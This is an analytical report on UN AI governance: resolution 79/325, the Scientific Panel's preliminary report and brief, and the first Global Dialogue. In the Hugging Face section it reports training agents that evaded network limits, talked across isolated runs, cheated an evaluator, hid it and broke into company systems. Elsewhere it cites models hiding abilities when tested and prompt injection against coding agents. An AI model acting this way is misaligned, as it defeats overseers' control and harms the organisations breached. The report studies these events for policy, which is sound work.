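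The Compact is soft law, and it left open how large the panel would be, who would choose its members and what the dialogue could decide. The Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to get 193 governments to agree on these points, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

### What resolution 79/325 provides

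The result was resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025. It has a short preamble and 12 numbered paragraphs.

Governments confined both bodies "to the non‑military domain". This restricts which uses of AI they can consider, whatever the model. The panel can presumably study whether a general-purpose model helps criminals write attack software, but it could not study an army's use of the same model.

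Paragraph 1 creates the panel, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They must give the Assembly one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to that used by the UN's climate panel. For example, they may report that a safeguard fails in half of all tests, but they may not tell governments to ban the model. They can add thematic briefs when they see a need. On a strict reading, the briefs belong in the annual report, but the panel published one separately in November 2026. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises it.

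The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and may set up working groups. The co-chairs update the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year. Nothing in the resolution lets governments edit or approve the report. This is an advantage over the climate panel, whose member governments approve its summaries line by line.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 cover appointments. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. He must give "due consideration" to government nominees but need not choose them. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

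The nationality limit narrows the choice of experts in a field that two countries dominate. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, warned that it could shut out excellent researchers, especially people with two nationalities. But a panel chosen on expertise alone might have looked American-dominated to most member states.

Paragraph 4 creates the dialogue as a place for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. Its stated purpose is to help AI serve the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. It lists seven topics, starting with safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The others are capacity gaps, AI's social and economic effects, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source software and models. The list does not mention loss of control or catastrophic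 misuse, and the Advisory Body's idea of reporting incidents was dropped.

Paragraphs 5 to 7 set the format of the dialogue. It meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN meeting. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, who pick the main topics and write a summary. Governments don't have to agree to the summary, so it can be frank but doesn't bind them.

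Only paragraph 8 points towards an agreement. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, in 2027, are to consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact.

**Paragraphs 9 to 12** cover support and renewal. UN agencies should take the two bodies' work into account when they help countries build capacity. The Secretary-General must find staff "within existing resources and mandates", and donors may contribute if they do so publicly. When governments review the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, they may decide whether the terms of both bodies continue. They could therefore rewrite the panel's terms before its first members are due to finish in early 2029.

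### What the negotiators took out

In February 2025 the two ambassadors proposed a more ambitious panel. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) included horizon scanning, early warnings about fast-moving technologies and the panel's own research on capacity gaps. The final text mentions none of these. In comments on the first full draft, the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for a clear statement that the panel would not conduct new research (ICC, 2025). The final wording about "existing research" comes close to that.

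The loss of early warnings matters because the Advisory Body had relied on continued scientific assessment when it decided that an agency could wait. The panel chooses its own subjects, so it can still publish a brief on a sudden danger, but it has no duty to do so and must rely on research others have already done.

Governments also changed the appointment process several times. In the first draft, the Secretary-General would appoint a committee of 20 experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect a second committee of 40 advisers, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups. In May the ambassadors replaced these with a single panel of 40 and an independent committee to choose it. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, they also added a "Plenary on AI", a new Assembly organ that would meet twice a year, elect half of the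 appointing committee and discuss the panel's work. By June both the plenary and the appointing committee had been dropped. The plenary would have given governments a permanent place to deal with AI, so its removal is a loss for anyone who hoped that the UN would do more than talk once a year. Its removal may have helped the panel, though, because the plenary would also have given governments more chances to pressure the experts.

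The longest argument seems to have been about what the dialogue should lead to. The May draft provided for a declaration on AI governance that the Assembly would adopt. In early June the ambassadors cut this to a chapter in the review of the Compact, as the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) shows. Three weeks later they proposed a separate resolution on AI governance, and in July they went back to a declaration, which governments would negotiate and companies and other groups could endorse. The final text replaced the negotiations with consultations and the declaration with "common understandings". Governments may still write these down and agree on them, but the resolution no longer provides for a document with a specified name and status.

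The Costa Rican ambassador, Chan Valverde, and her Spanish colleague had hoped the July version would be final. On 17 July they put it under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a government objects before a deadline, and gave governments until one o'clock the next afternoon (Chan Valverde, 2025). At least one government presumably objected, because a fifth revision followed on 1 August.

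Plans for support staff were also scaled back. The first draft called for the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat for the two bodies, while the final one calls only for suitable support from existing resources. In practice, four UN offices, including the ITU and UNESCO, share the work for the dialogue, according to the United Nations (2026).

Some provisions became stronger. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the third required it, added the ban on UN staff and allowed more frequent reports to the Assembly. The limit to civilian AI tightened over the same weeks. In June it described the resolution's subject, and by July it also restricted what the panel and the dialogue could do.

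The governments negotiated in private, so it is hard to say which of them were behind each change. Rahimi-Midani writes that in eight months they invited outside groups only twice, for a couple of hours each time. Iran stated openly that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and Rahimi-Midani thinks that others quietly agreed. According to the United Nations' record, when the resolution passed, Iraq claimed credit for "considerable flexibility" on behalf of the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, and the EU praised the panel's independence.

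### The network and the missing fund

The network of training centres opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the first dialogue. Kenya and Saudi Arabia had started the project, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Its members are mainly universities, research centres and civil-society organisations from more than 20 countries, according to HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute and the network's first German member. China has nominated a centre and praised the launch. Members can share courses and expertise fairly cheaply. Computing power costs much more, and the Advisory Body expected much of the money to come through the fund.

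Guterres's July 2025 report proposed raising an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The money would help the least prepared countries reach a basic level of skills, computing, data and models within two to four years. One option was for large technology platforms to voluntarily give 0.01% to 0.05% of certain transactions. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (United Nations transcript). Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that in July he was still promising to present recommendations soon, and there is no sign that the fund had opened by early December.

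Even the full $3 billion would come to only about $25 million each if divided equally among the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run. The fund could usefully pay for teachers, local-language data and shared machines for small models, but it would not make any of these countries a developer of frontier AI.

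| Recommendation of 2024 | Position in early December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | At work since February 2026 | Quarterly digests; a duty to report on new risks |
| Policy dialogue | First met in July 2026 | A second meeting each year; incident reports |
| Standards exchange | The ITU and other standards bodies opened a shared database of AI standards in 2025 | Agreed definitions of basic terms |
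| Capacity network | Open since July 2026, with members from more than 20 countries | Large-scale shared computing power |
| Global fund | A proposal with a $3 billion target | The fund itself |
| Data framework | A UN working group discusses data governance in general | Common rules for AI training data |
| AI office | The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, set up in 2025, covers AI among other subjects | An office devoted to AI |

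## What does the UN's scientific panel do, and how sound is its work?

The Scientific Panel's 40 members review research on AI for all UN member states. They published a preliminary report in July 2026 and their first brief in September. The report is a broad and mostly careful survey, but the members wrote it in a few weeks and did not grade their confidence in its findings. They relied on an earlier report, led by one of their co-chairs, for several claims about severe risk. The brief, on AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face, is probably more useful to governments because it explains a serious accident about two months after the public learned of it.

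### How the UN chose the members

Anyone could apply to join the panel, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries, about 65 for each seat, did so between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres then picked 40, primarily for their expertise, but he also had to balance disciplines, regions and gender, and to consider governments' nominees. He announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the General Assembly voted on it eight days later.

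The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the most the rules allow. China and the United States, whose companies make nearly all frontier AI, therefore hold four seats, while African countries hold eight. Much of the panel's work concerns clinics, schools and farms in countries that import AI, so this split makes more sense than it would for a panel that studied only frontier models. Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. Adji Bousso Dieng, the Senegalese member, teaches at Princeton, for example.

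The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, but 72 states did not vote. The United States objected to the panel itself. According to the United Nations, the US representative said the UN should keep to its "core missions" of peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Many American allies disagreed, and Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

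Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert. Its representative said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and saw a possible conflict of interest. The rules have a gap here. Candidates must disclose such ties, but the resolution bars only UN staff, so a bank manager or a technology company employee can serve after declaring the job. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one expert and accept the other 39.

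### How the panel works

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They first met in person in Madrid in April, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and held more than 60 online meetings before the report came out. They also briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

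UN staff help with the panel's work but do not control it. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates a secretariat that includes people from the ITU and UNESCO. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the preliminary report, and they answered to the panel on content. No UN official has to approve the findings.

### The preliminary report

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months of preparation. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May. The members divided the subject into seven domains.

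| Domain | Main finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | AI's abilities are growing quickly, perhaps faster than before, and test methods lag behind | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring real gains where local services can act on the results | In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes |
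| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills and data, and it is unclear who will capture them | Employment of young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms; Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | AI agents can attack computer systems and are easy to attack themselves | Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code fooled coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
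| Human rights, information and democracy | Harm comes mainly from the way companies design and deploy systems, less from single outputs | Extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI works poorly in most languages, and people use chatbots for therapy well ahead of the safety evidence | A translation system turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia |
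| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 kinds of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects | Some instruments have no measurement tools at all |

For AI safety, the most useful part of the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains why a good test result is weak evidence that a model is safe. The model may have memorised the answers during training, or it may score so highly that the test can't distinguish it from a more capable one. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use, for example by hiding a dangerous ability. The company that built the model often designs the safety tests itself, so a government without its own access to the model has little more than the developer's word to rely on.

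The members describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good rules, but AI changes so fast that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is solid. The dilemma is real, but governments can't decide what to do from it alone, because the same reasoning could justify early action on weak evidence about almost any new technology. The panel leaves the choice to governments.

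The report also discusses AI's benefits at length. In one experiment it cites, nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye practised mathematics. Those using an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those using a tutor that gave step-by-step hints did 127% better. On a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the hint-giving tutor reduced this harm. The panel took this as evidence that results depend on how people design and use the system, and it reached a similar view of AI in health care and farming.

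### Confidence, disagreement and haste

The members described the report as a "broad consensus" and said none of them had to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on". These descriptions are not quite consistent, because if a member could reject a finding, the report contains more than the agreed minimum. Readers also cannot tell which findings anyone rejected. Ressa also called the report "the floor of our concern", which implies that everything the members left out was more alarming. But a member who thinks the risks are exaggerated would have had to compromise too, so the report may also leave out less alarming views.

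The panel attached no confidence levels to its findings. The IPCC uses a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Without such a scale, readers will find it hard to tell the panel's firm findings from its guesses. For example, the report's figures on who makes AI chips rest on market data, but the panel stated just as flatly its speculative forecast that AI agents will organise and improve themselves in the long term.

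The panel handled uncertainty better in economics. It set out forecasts ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. It also listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs, how much AI could help a terrorist group start a pandemic, and whether existing rules for AI work.

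In its haste, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI misstated two findings in its executive summary. It wrote that automated laboratories had sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold, but the main text reports a tenfold increase in the data that such laboratories produce, which is a much weaker result. The summary also states that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. In the main text, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States. Neither error affects the panel's main conclusions, but many officials will read only the summary, which is available in six languages, while the full report is available in two.

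### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around the limits on their network access and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

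Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found and contained an autonomous agent inside its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Scientific American reported that the agent had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. At that point, Hugging Face was still checking whether the breach had affected its customers' data.

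The panel published its brief on 21 September. The members drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and earlier research. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control and said that all of them had been present:

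- **A misaligned goal.** The agent pursues something its developers do not want. Training can cause this. If developers reward a model for high scores, it may learn to cheat (reward hacking) or to interfere with the process that awards the score (reward tampering).
- **The capability to pursue it.** These agents were good enough at hacking to find a way out of the test and into another company's systems.
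- **An environment that allows it.** OpenAI's network restrictions had gaps that the agents could use.

If loss of control requires all three, removing any one of them prevents it. Tightening network security was probably the easiest option, and the panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglect of basic cybersecurity. It worried more that security measures may fail against future agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them. Developers would then have to correct the agents' goals, and the panel doubts that current training methods can do this reliably.

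People stopped these agents, so the incident was not a loss of control as the panel defines it. The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but they refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. They described practices from aviation, nuclear power and other fields, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but made no recommendations.

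This restraint suits the evidence. A single breach with limited damage proves that such a failure can reach real companies, but it is little evidence of how often that will happen or how bad it could get. The panel was less restrained in its press release, where it wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a strong conclusion to draw from one breach, even with the laboratory research behind it.

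The brief's most practical point is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. This is a strong argument for countries to share incident reports, the task that governments dropped when they designed the Global Dialogue.

### Keeping pace with the technology

The panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. METR, which produces this measure, defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) described the trend as a doubling of "task complexity". Length is only a rough guide to complexity, and software may not be typical of other work, because computers can often check the results, which gives models plenty of practice.

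Something that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. With a doubling time of seven months, that is 2^1.71, or about 3.3. With four months, it is 2^3, or 8. Suppose that the best systems could complete four-hour tasks in May 2026, when the panel's data end. If the trend held, they would manage tasks of 13 to 32 hours by May 2027, when the next annual report is due. A minister still relying on the old report at that point would underestimate the length of the tasks these systems can complete by a factor of about three to eight.

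Short briefs help with this. The one on Hugging Face came out 67 days after the company announced the breach, and in that time the same trend adds only about a quarter to a half. But a brief covers one subject, so a government that wants the whole picture still has to wait for the annual report. Briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for the Group of 77, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The panel released the Hugging Face brief as an "advance unedited version".

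The delay in the research itself is harder to solve. The panel can only assess work that others have done, and Bengio told reporters that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years. Over two years, the trend would multiply task length by 11 to 64, so economists may be describing the effects of systems that few people still use. Briefs cannot remove this delay, and they work best for incidents, where most of the facts are available once the companies disclose them.

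### Comparison with the climate panel

Governments have a much larger role in the IPCC than in the AI panel. They help define the IPCC's questions, comment on drafts and approve its summaries. Asked about the comparison at the launch, Bengio said that truth gets distorted when it is mixed with preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

But a government that has approved a sentence finds it hard to dispute later, and diplomats can treat that sentence as common ground. Nobody can hold the United States or China to anything in the AI panel's report, because neither government has approved any of it.

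The panel's independence still seems the better choice for AI. The IPCC approves its summaries by consensus, so a few determined governments can hold up a text, and the United States did not want this panel to exist. Under the IPCC's rules, the panel would probably not have published a report in July 2026. The IPCC's cycles also last six to seven years, and even at the slower rate, the length of tasks in METR's trend would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

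The AI panel would benefit from an expert review like the IPCC's, and could adopt one without also requiring government approval. The IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who dealt with more than 78,000 comments on their drafts. The AI panel put off wider consultation with outside experts until after its preliminary report. Even two weeks of open comment would probably have caught the mistakes in the summary.

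### The International AI Safety Report

The closest counterpart to the panel's work is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN backed the project (Bengio, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). An interim edition appeared in 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025 (UK government, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). The second full edition followed in February 2026.

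| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution of 2025 | Countries at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Two UN bodies, 1988 |
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio | Hundreds of scientists for each full assessment |
| Role of governments | Hear updates and give views | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Approve the summaries |
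| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Climate change |
| Full reports | Yearly | Roughly yearly | Every six to seven years |

The safety report covers fewer topics than the panel does, but in more depth. It concentrates on what general-purpose models can do, how they could cause serious harm and which safeguards work. The panel covers much of this too, and adds farming, schools, languages, children's rights and the economy. Reviewers from civil-society organisations and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on the safety report's 2026 edition.

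The panel's preliminary report adds little on severe risk. The panel cites the safety report for the evidence dilemma, the dependence of safety testing on developers' goodwill, and the risks of misaligned AI. Because Bengio leads both projects, governments should not treat their agreement as two independent findings.

In its FAQ, the panel answers the charge of duplication by contrasting its continuous work with "one-off reports", but that describes the safety report poorly, since it has appeared in three successive years. A better defence is that the two serve different readers. Every UN member joined the consensus that created the panel, including more than a hundred countries that had no part in the summits. A health minister in one of those countries may learn more from the Tigrinya mistranslation than from a chapter on technical safeguards. The overlap on severe risk is harder to defend,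 because it occupies people who could be studying something else.

### Critics on corporate responsibility

Two articles in Tech Policy Press, an American publication, accuse the panel of hiding the part that companies play. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, starts from the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which mentions neither objectives nor designers. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and that people have designed to work with some autonomy. In 2023 it dropped both the human-defined objectives and the design by people, and the EU's AI Act restored only the second. Salvaggio fears that the panel's omission will carry over into the policies that governments base on its report.

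Salvaggio is right about the wording, and governments do copy definitions, as the EU did from the OECD. But elsewhere in the report the members say that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. They also trace harm mainly to design and deployment, in a passage that he calls sensible. A definition also doesn't settle who is liable. The AI Act's definition leaves out human objectives too, but other articles of the Act impose duties on the companies that supply AI systems. The panel could answer most of the objection by adding a sentence on who builds and trains these systems.

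*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the Hugging Face brief. It argues that the incident was mainly a failure of corporate oversight, and that the panel treated it as a technical mystery about misaligned models and neglected the established law on corporate liability. Dignum was a member of the Advisory Body that proposed the panel.

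The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since the panel also said that basic security had been neglected. Misalignment doesn't excuse OpenAI, because the company chose the training methods, the tasks and the network. But the diagnosis affects the remedy. If OpenAI was careless, courts and fines could push it and its competitors to take more care. If nobody yet knows how to train an agent that reliably obeys, careful companies will have such accidents too, and governments would need to consider limits on what companies may train and test. The evidence from this incident fits both explanations, so liability law deserves at least as much attention as aviation safety practices.

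### Critics on independence

Oweke is more concerned with the balance between science and politics. The panel would lose its scientific credibility if governments were too involved, and it would become irrelevant to policymakers if it were completely isolated from them. He recalls that in the negotiations, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution was vague and did not specify how the panel should make its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides such rules.

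The panel can fill this gap itself. At the vote in February 2026, Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. In October, Tucker and colleagues still criticised the panel as opaque. Published rules would not reduce its independence, and they could let members record dissent from particular findings.

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. Their knowledge is hard to replace, because few outsiders see how companies build frontier models. But even a group this small can get a sentence softened when a text needs broad consensus. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The Hugging Face brief is unflattering to OpenAI,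 so it shows no obvious sign of being shaped by such ties. Still, the panel relies on members' disclosures to protect its independence, and these can reassure outsiders only if they are public.

Bengio's several roles are a more visible problem. At the Security Council two days after the brief came out, he called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He has been open about this, and told reporters in July that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates outside the panel, as many climate scientists do. But the panel's best answer to the charge of playing politics is that it makes no recommendations, and a government that opposes licensing can easily reply that the panel's co-chair does. If someone other than Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, governments would at least have a second opinion on severe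 risk.

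## What did the first Global Dialogue settle, and where do governments disagree?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance settled very little when it first met, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its two co-chairs recorded four points on which they saw views converging, none of which commits anyone to anything. Nearly all governments accept the UN as a place to discuss AI, but they want different things from the discussion. Developing countries mostly want access to the technology, the European Union wants human rights law to guide it, and hardly any government puts severe risk first. In November a UN committee split 79 to 57 over a Russian draft on AI. The vote made the disagreement look worse than it is, because many governments that opposed the draft support the two UN bodies it was about.

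### The Geneva meeting

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the meeting after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computers, data and institutions that a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Governments may still take the risks seriously, since a ministry with nobody who can test a model has good reason to ask for that expertise first.

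Attendance figures vary widely. The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, as CADE reported in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tammsaar told the closing ceremony that there were more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, but the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows that he was counting registrations. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The summary's country count is probably the best, and it means about 84% of UN members took part.

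The co-chairs divided the subject into four themes: AI's opportunities and effects; the gaps between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including the compatibility of national rules; and human rights, including transparency and human oversight. The Scientific Panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the sessions on opportunities and on gaps between countries ran at the same time that afternoon, so an official attending alone had to choose between them.

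The two plenary segments for governments' speeches were scheduled to last three and a half hours in total, or 77 seconds for each of the 163 delegations if they shared the time equally. López said at the close that she hoped to have more time to hear all the speakers.

The United States rejects global governance of AI but sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the country as absent from the Dialogue or peripheral to it. Peripheral seems right, because an official at her level can deliver a position but probably cannot negotiate one. The United States lost little by sending someone at that level, since nobody in Geneva was negotiating.

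### What the co-chairs recorded

The summary lists four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Lasting gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
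- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

It is hard to imagine a government objecting to any of the four, except perhaps the United States to the last.

The list has no separate point on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It includes only the less contentious half of that theme, the compatibility of national rules, as part of the fourth point. The list mentions risks in general and harm to children, but not loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Yet the meeting had begun with a scientific report that found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and Tammsaar warned at the end that AI's capabilities were growing faster than people's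 ability to verify and govern them. Part of the explanation is that the Dialogue's mandate doesn't mention loss of control. Timing may also have contributed, since Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents nine days after the meeting ended, so delegates had no such accident to discuss.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil-society groups urged the co-chairs to list uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including mass biometric surveillance, harmful social scoring and systems that meaningfully help people to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also wanted a precautionary approach to be the baseline for all AI development. The four points contain neither the list nor the precautionary approach. They do include children's safety and developing countries' access, which Secretary-General Guterres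 had proposed at the opening, but not his target of running all AI data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

The most concrete result of the two days was an enlarged version of the AI Resource Hub, a website launched by UN agencies where officials can look for courses, fellowships and technical help. A small ministry can now at least find out what is on offer. UNESCO's representative told the meeting that the hub covered 623 initiatives by 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of the initiatives, or 14%, involved more than one body, which suggests that UN bodies seldom work together on AI.

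### What governments want from the UN

In the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave these figures, as reported in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

The Group of 77, which negotiates jointly with China at the UN, named robust capacity-building and meaningful participation as core priorities when the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in 2025, according to the United Nations. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and warned that poorer countries could become dependent on foreign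 systems, some trained on those countries' own data.

*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compared the written statements and found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement from the Group of 77 and China. By contrast, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be "grounded in international human rights law".

Uruguay's delegation delivered the bloc's statement, according to the heading of G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). The delegation invoked human rights when speaking for its own country but not when speaking for the bloc. The omission is therefore evidence of what more than 130 governments could agree to say together, and much weaker evidence of what each of them believes. Japan's statement didn't mention human rights either, so the disagreement isn't simply between rich and poor countries.

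Before the meeting, the EU named synergy, universality, inclusivity and the primacy of international law as its aims and wanted to avoid further fragmentation, according to EEAS's *EU Statement*. Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports that the EU also wanted governments to prepare their institutions for AI agents, surveillance and harmful AI-generated content. In Geneva, its representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. AI safety is therefore one of several concerns in the EU's position. Romania went further than most, with its delegate saying that human judgement must remain sovereign where AI's destructive potential is greatest and welcoming the talks between the leading AI powers.

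Since 2023, China has supported talks within the UN on an international institution for AI, although it is also setting up its own organisation in Shanghai. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about AI gaps between countries, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). A forum in which every state has an equal voice suits China well because most members are developing countries that want technology, and China can offer them capable models cheaply or for free.

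Russia's deputy minister for digital development complained in Geneva that the makers of models and chips sometimes restrict who can use their products. He offered to share Russia's experience of building models on "national values". The only risk he named was that AI would become the privilege of a small circle of people.

| | Main concern at the UN | Place of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 | Access, capacity and a say in the rules | Behind development |
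| European Union | Human rights law and independent science | One of several risks, with AI agents named among them |
| China | Gaps between countries, with the UN at the centre | Supports human control of AI in general terms |
| Russia | Freedom from foreign restrictions | Missing from its Geneva speech |
| United States | Adoption, growth and liberty | A matter for national decisions and talks with China |

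### The vote on the Russian draft

In late November 2026 Russia submitted a draft resolution on AI to the Assembly's Second Committee. It had 13 points, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft supported the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and endorsed the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can help development. It also said that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which is very close to the co-chairs' third point from Geneva.

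The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so 114 of the UN's 193 members did not support it.

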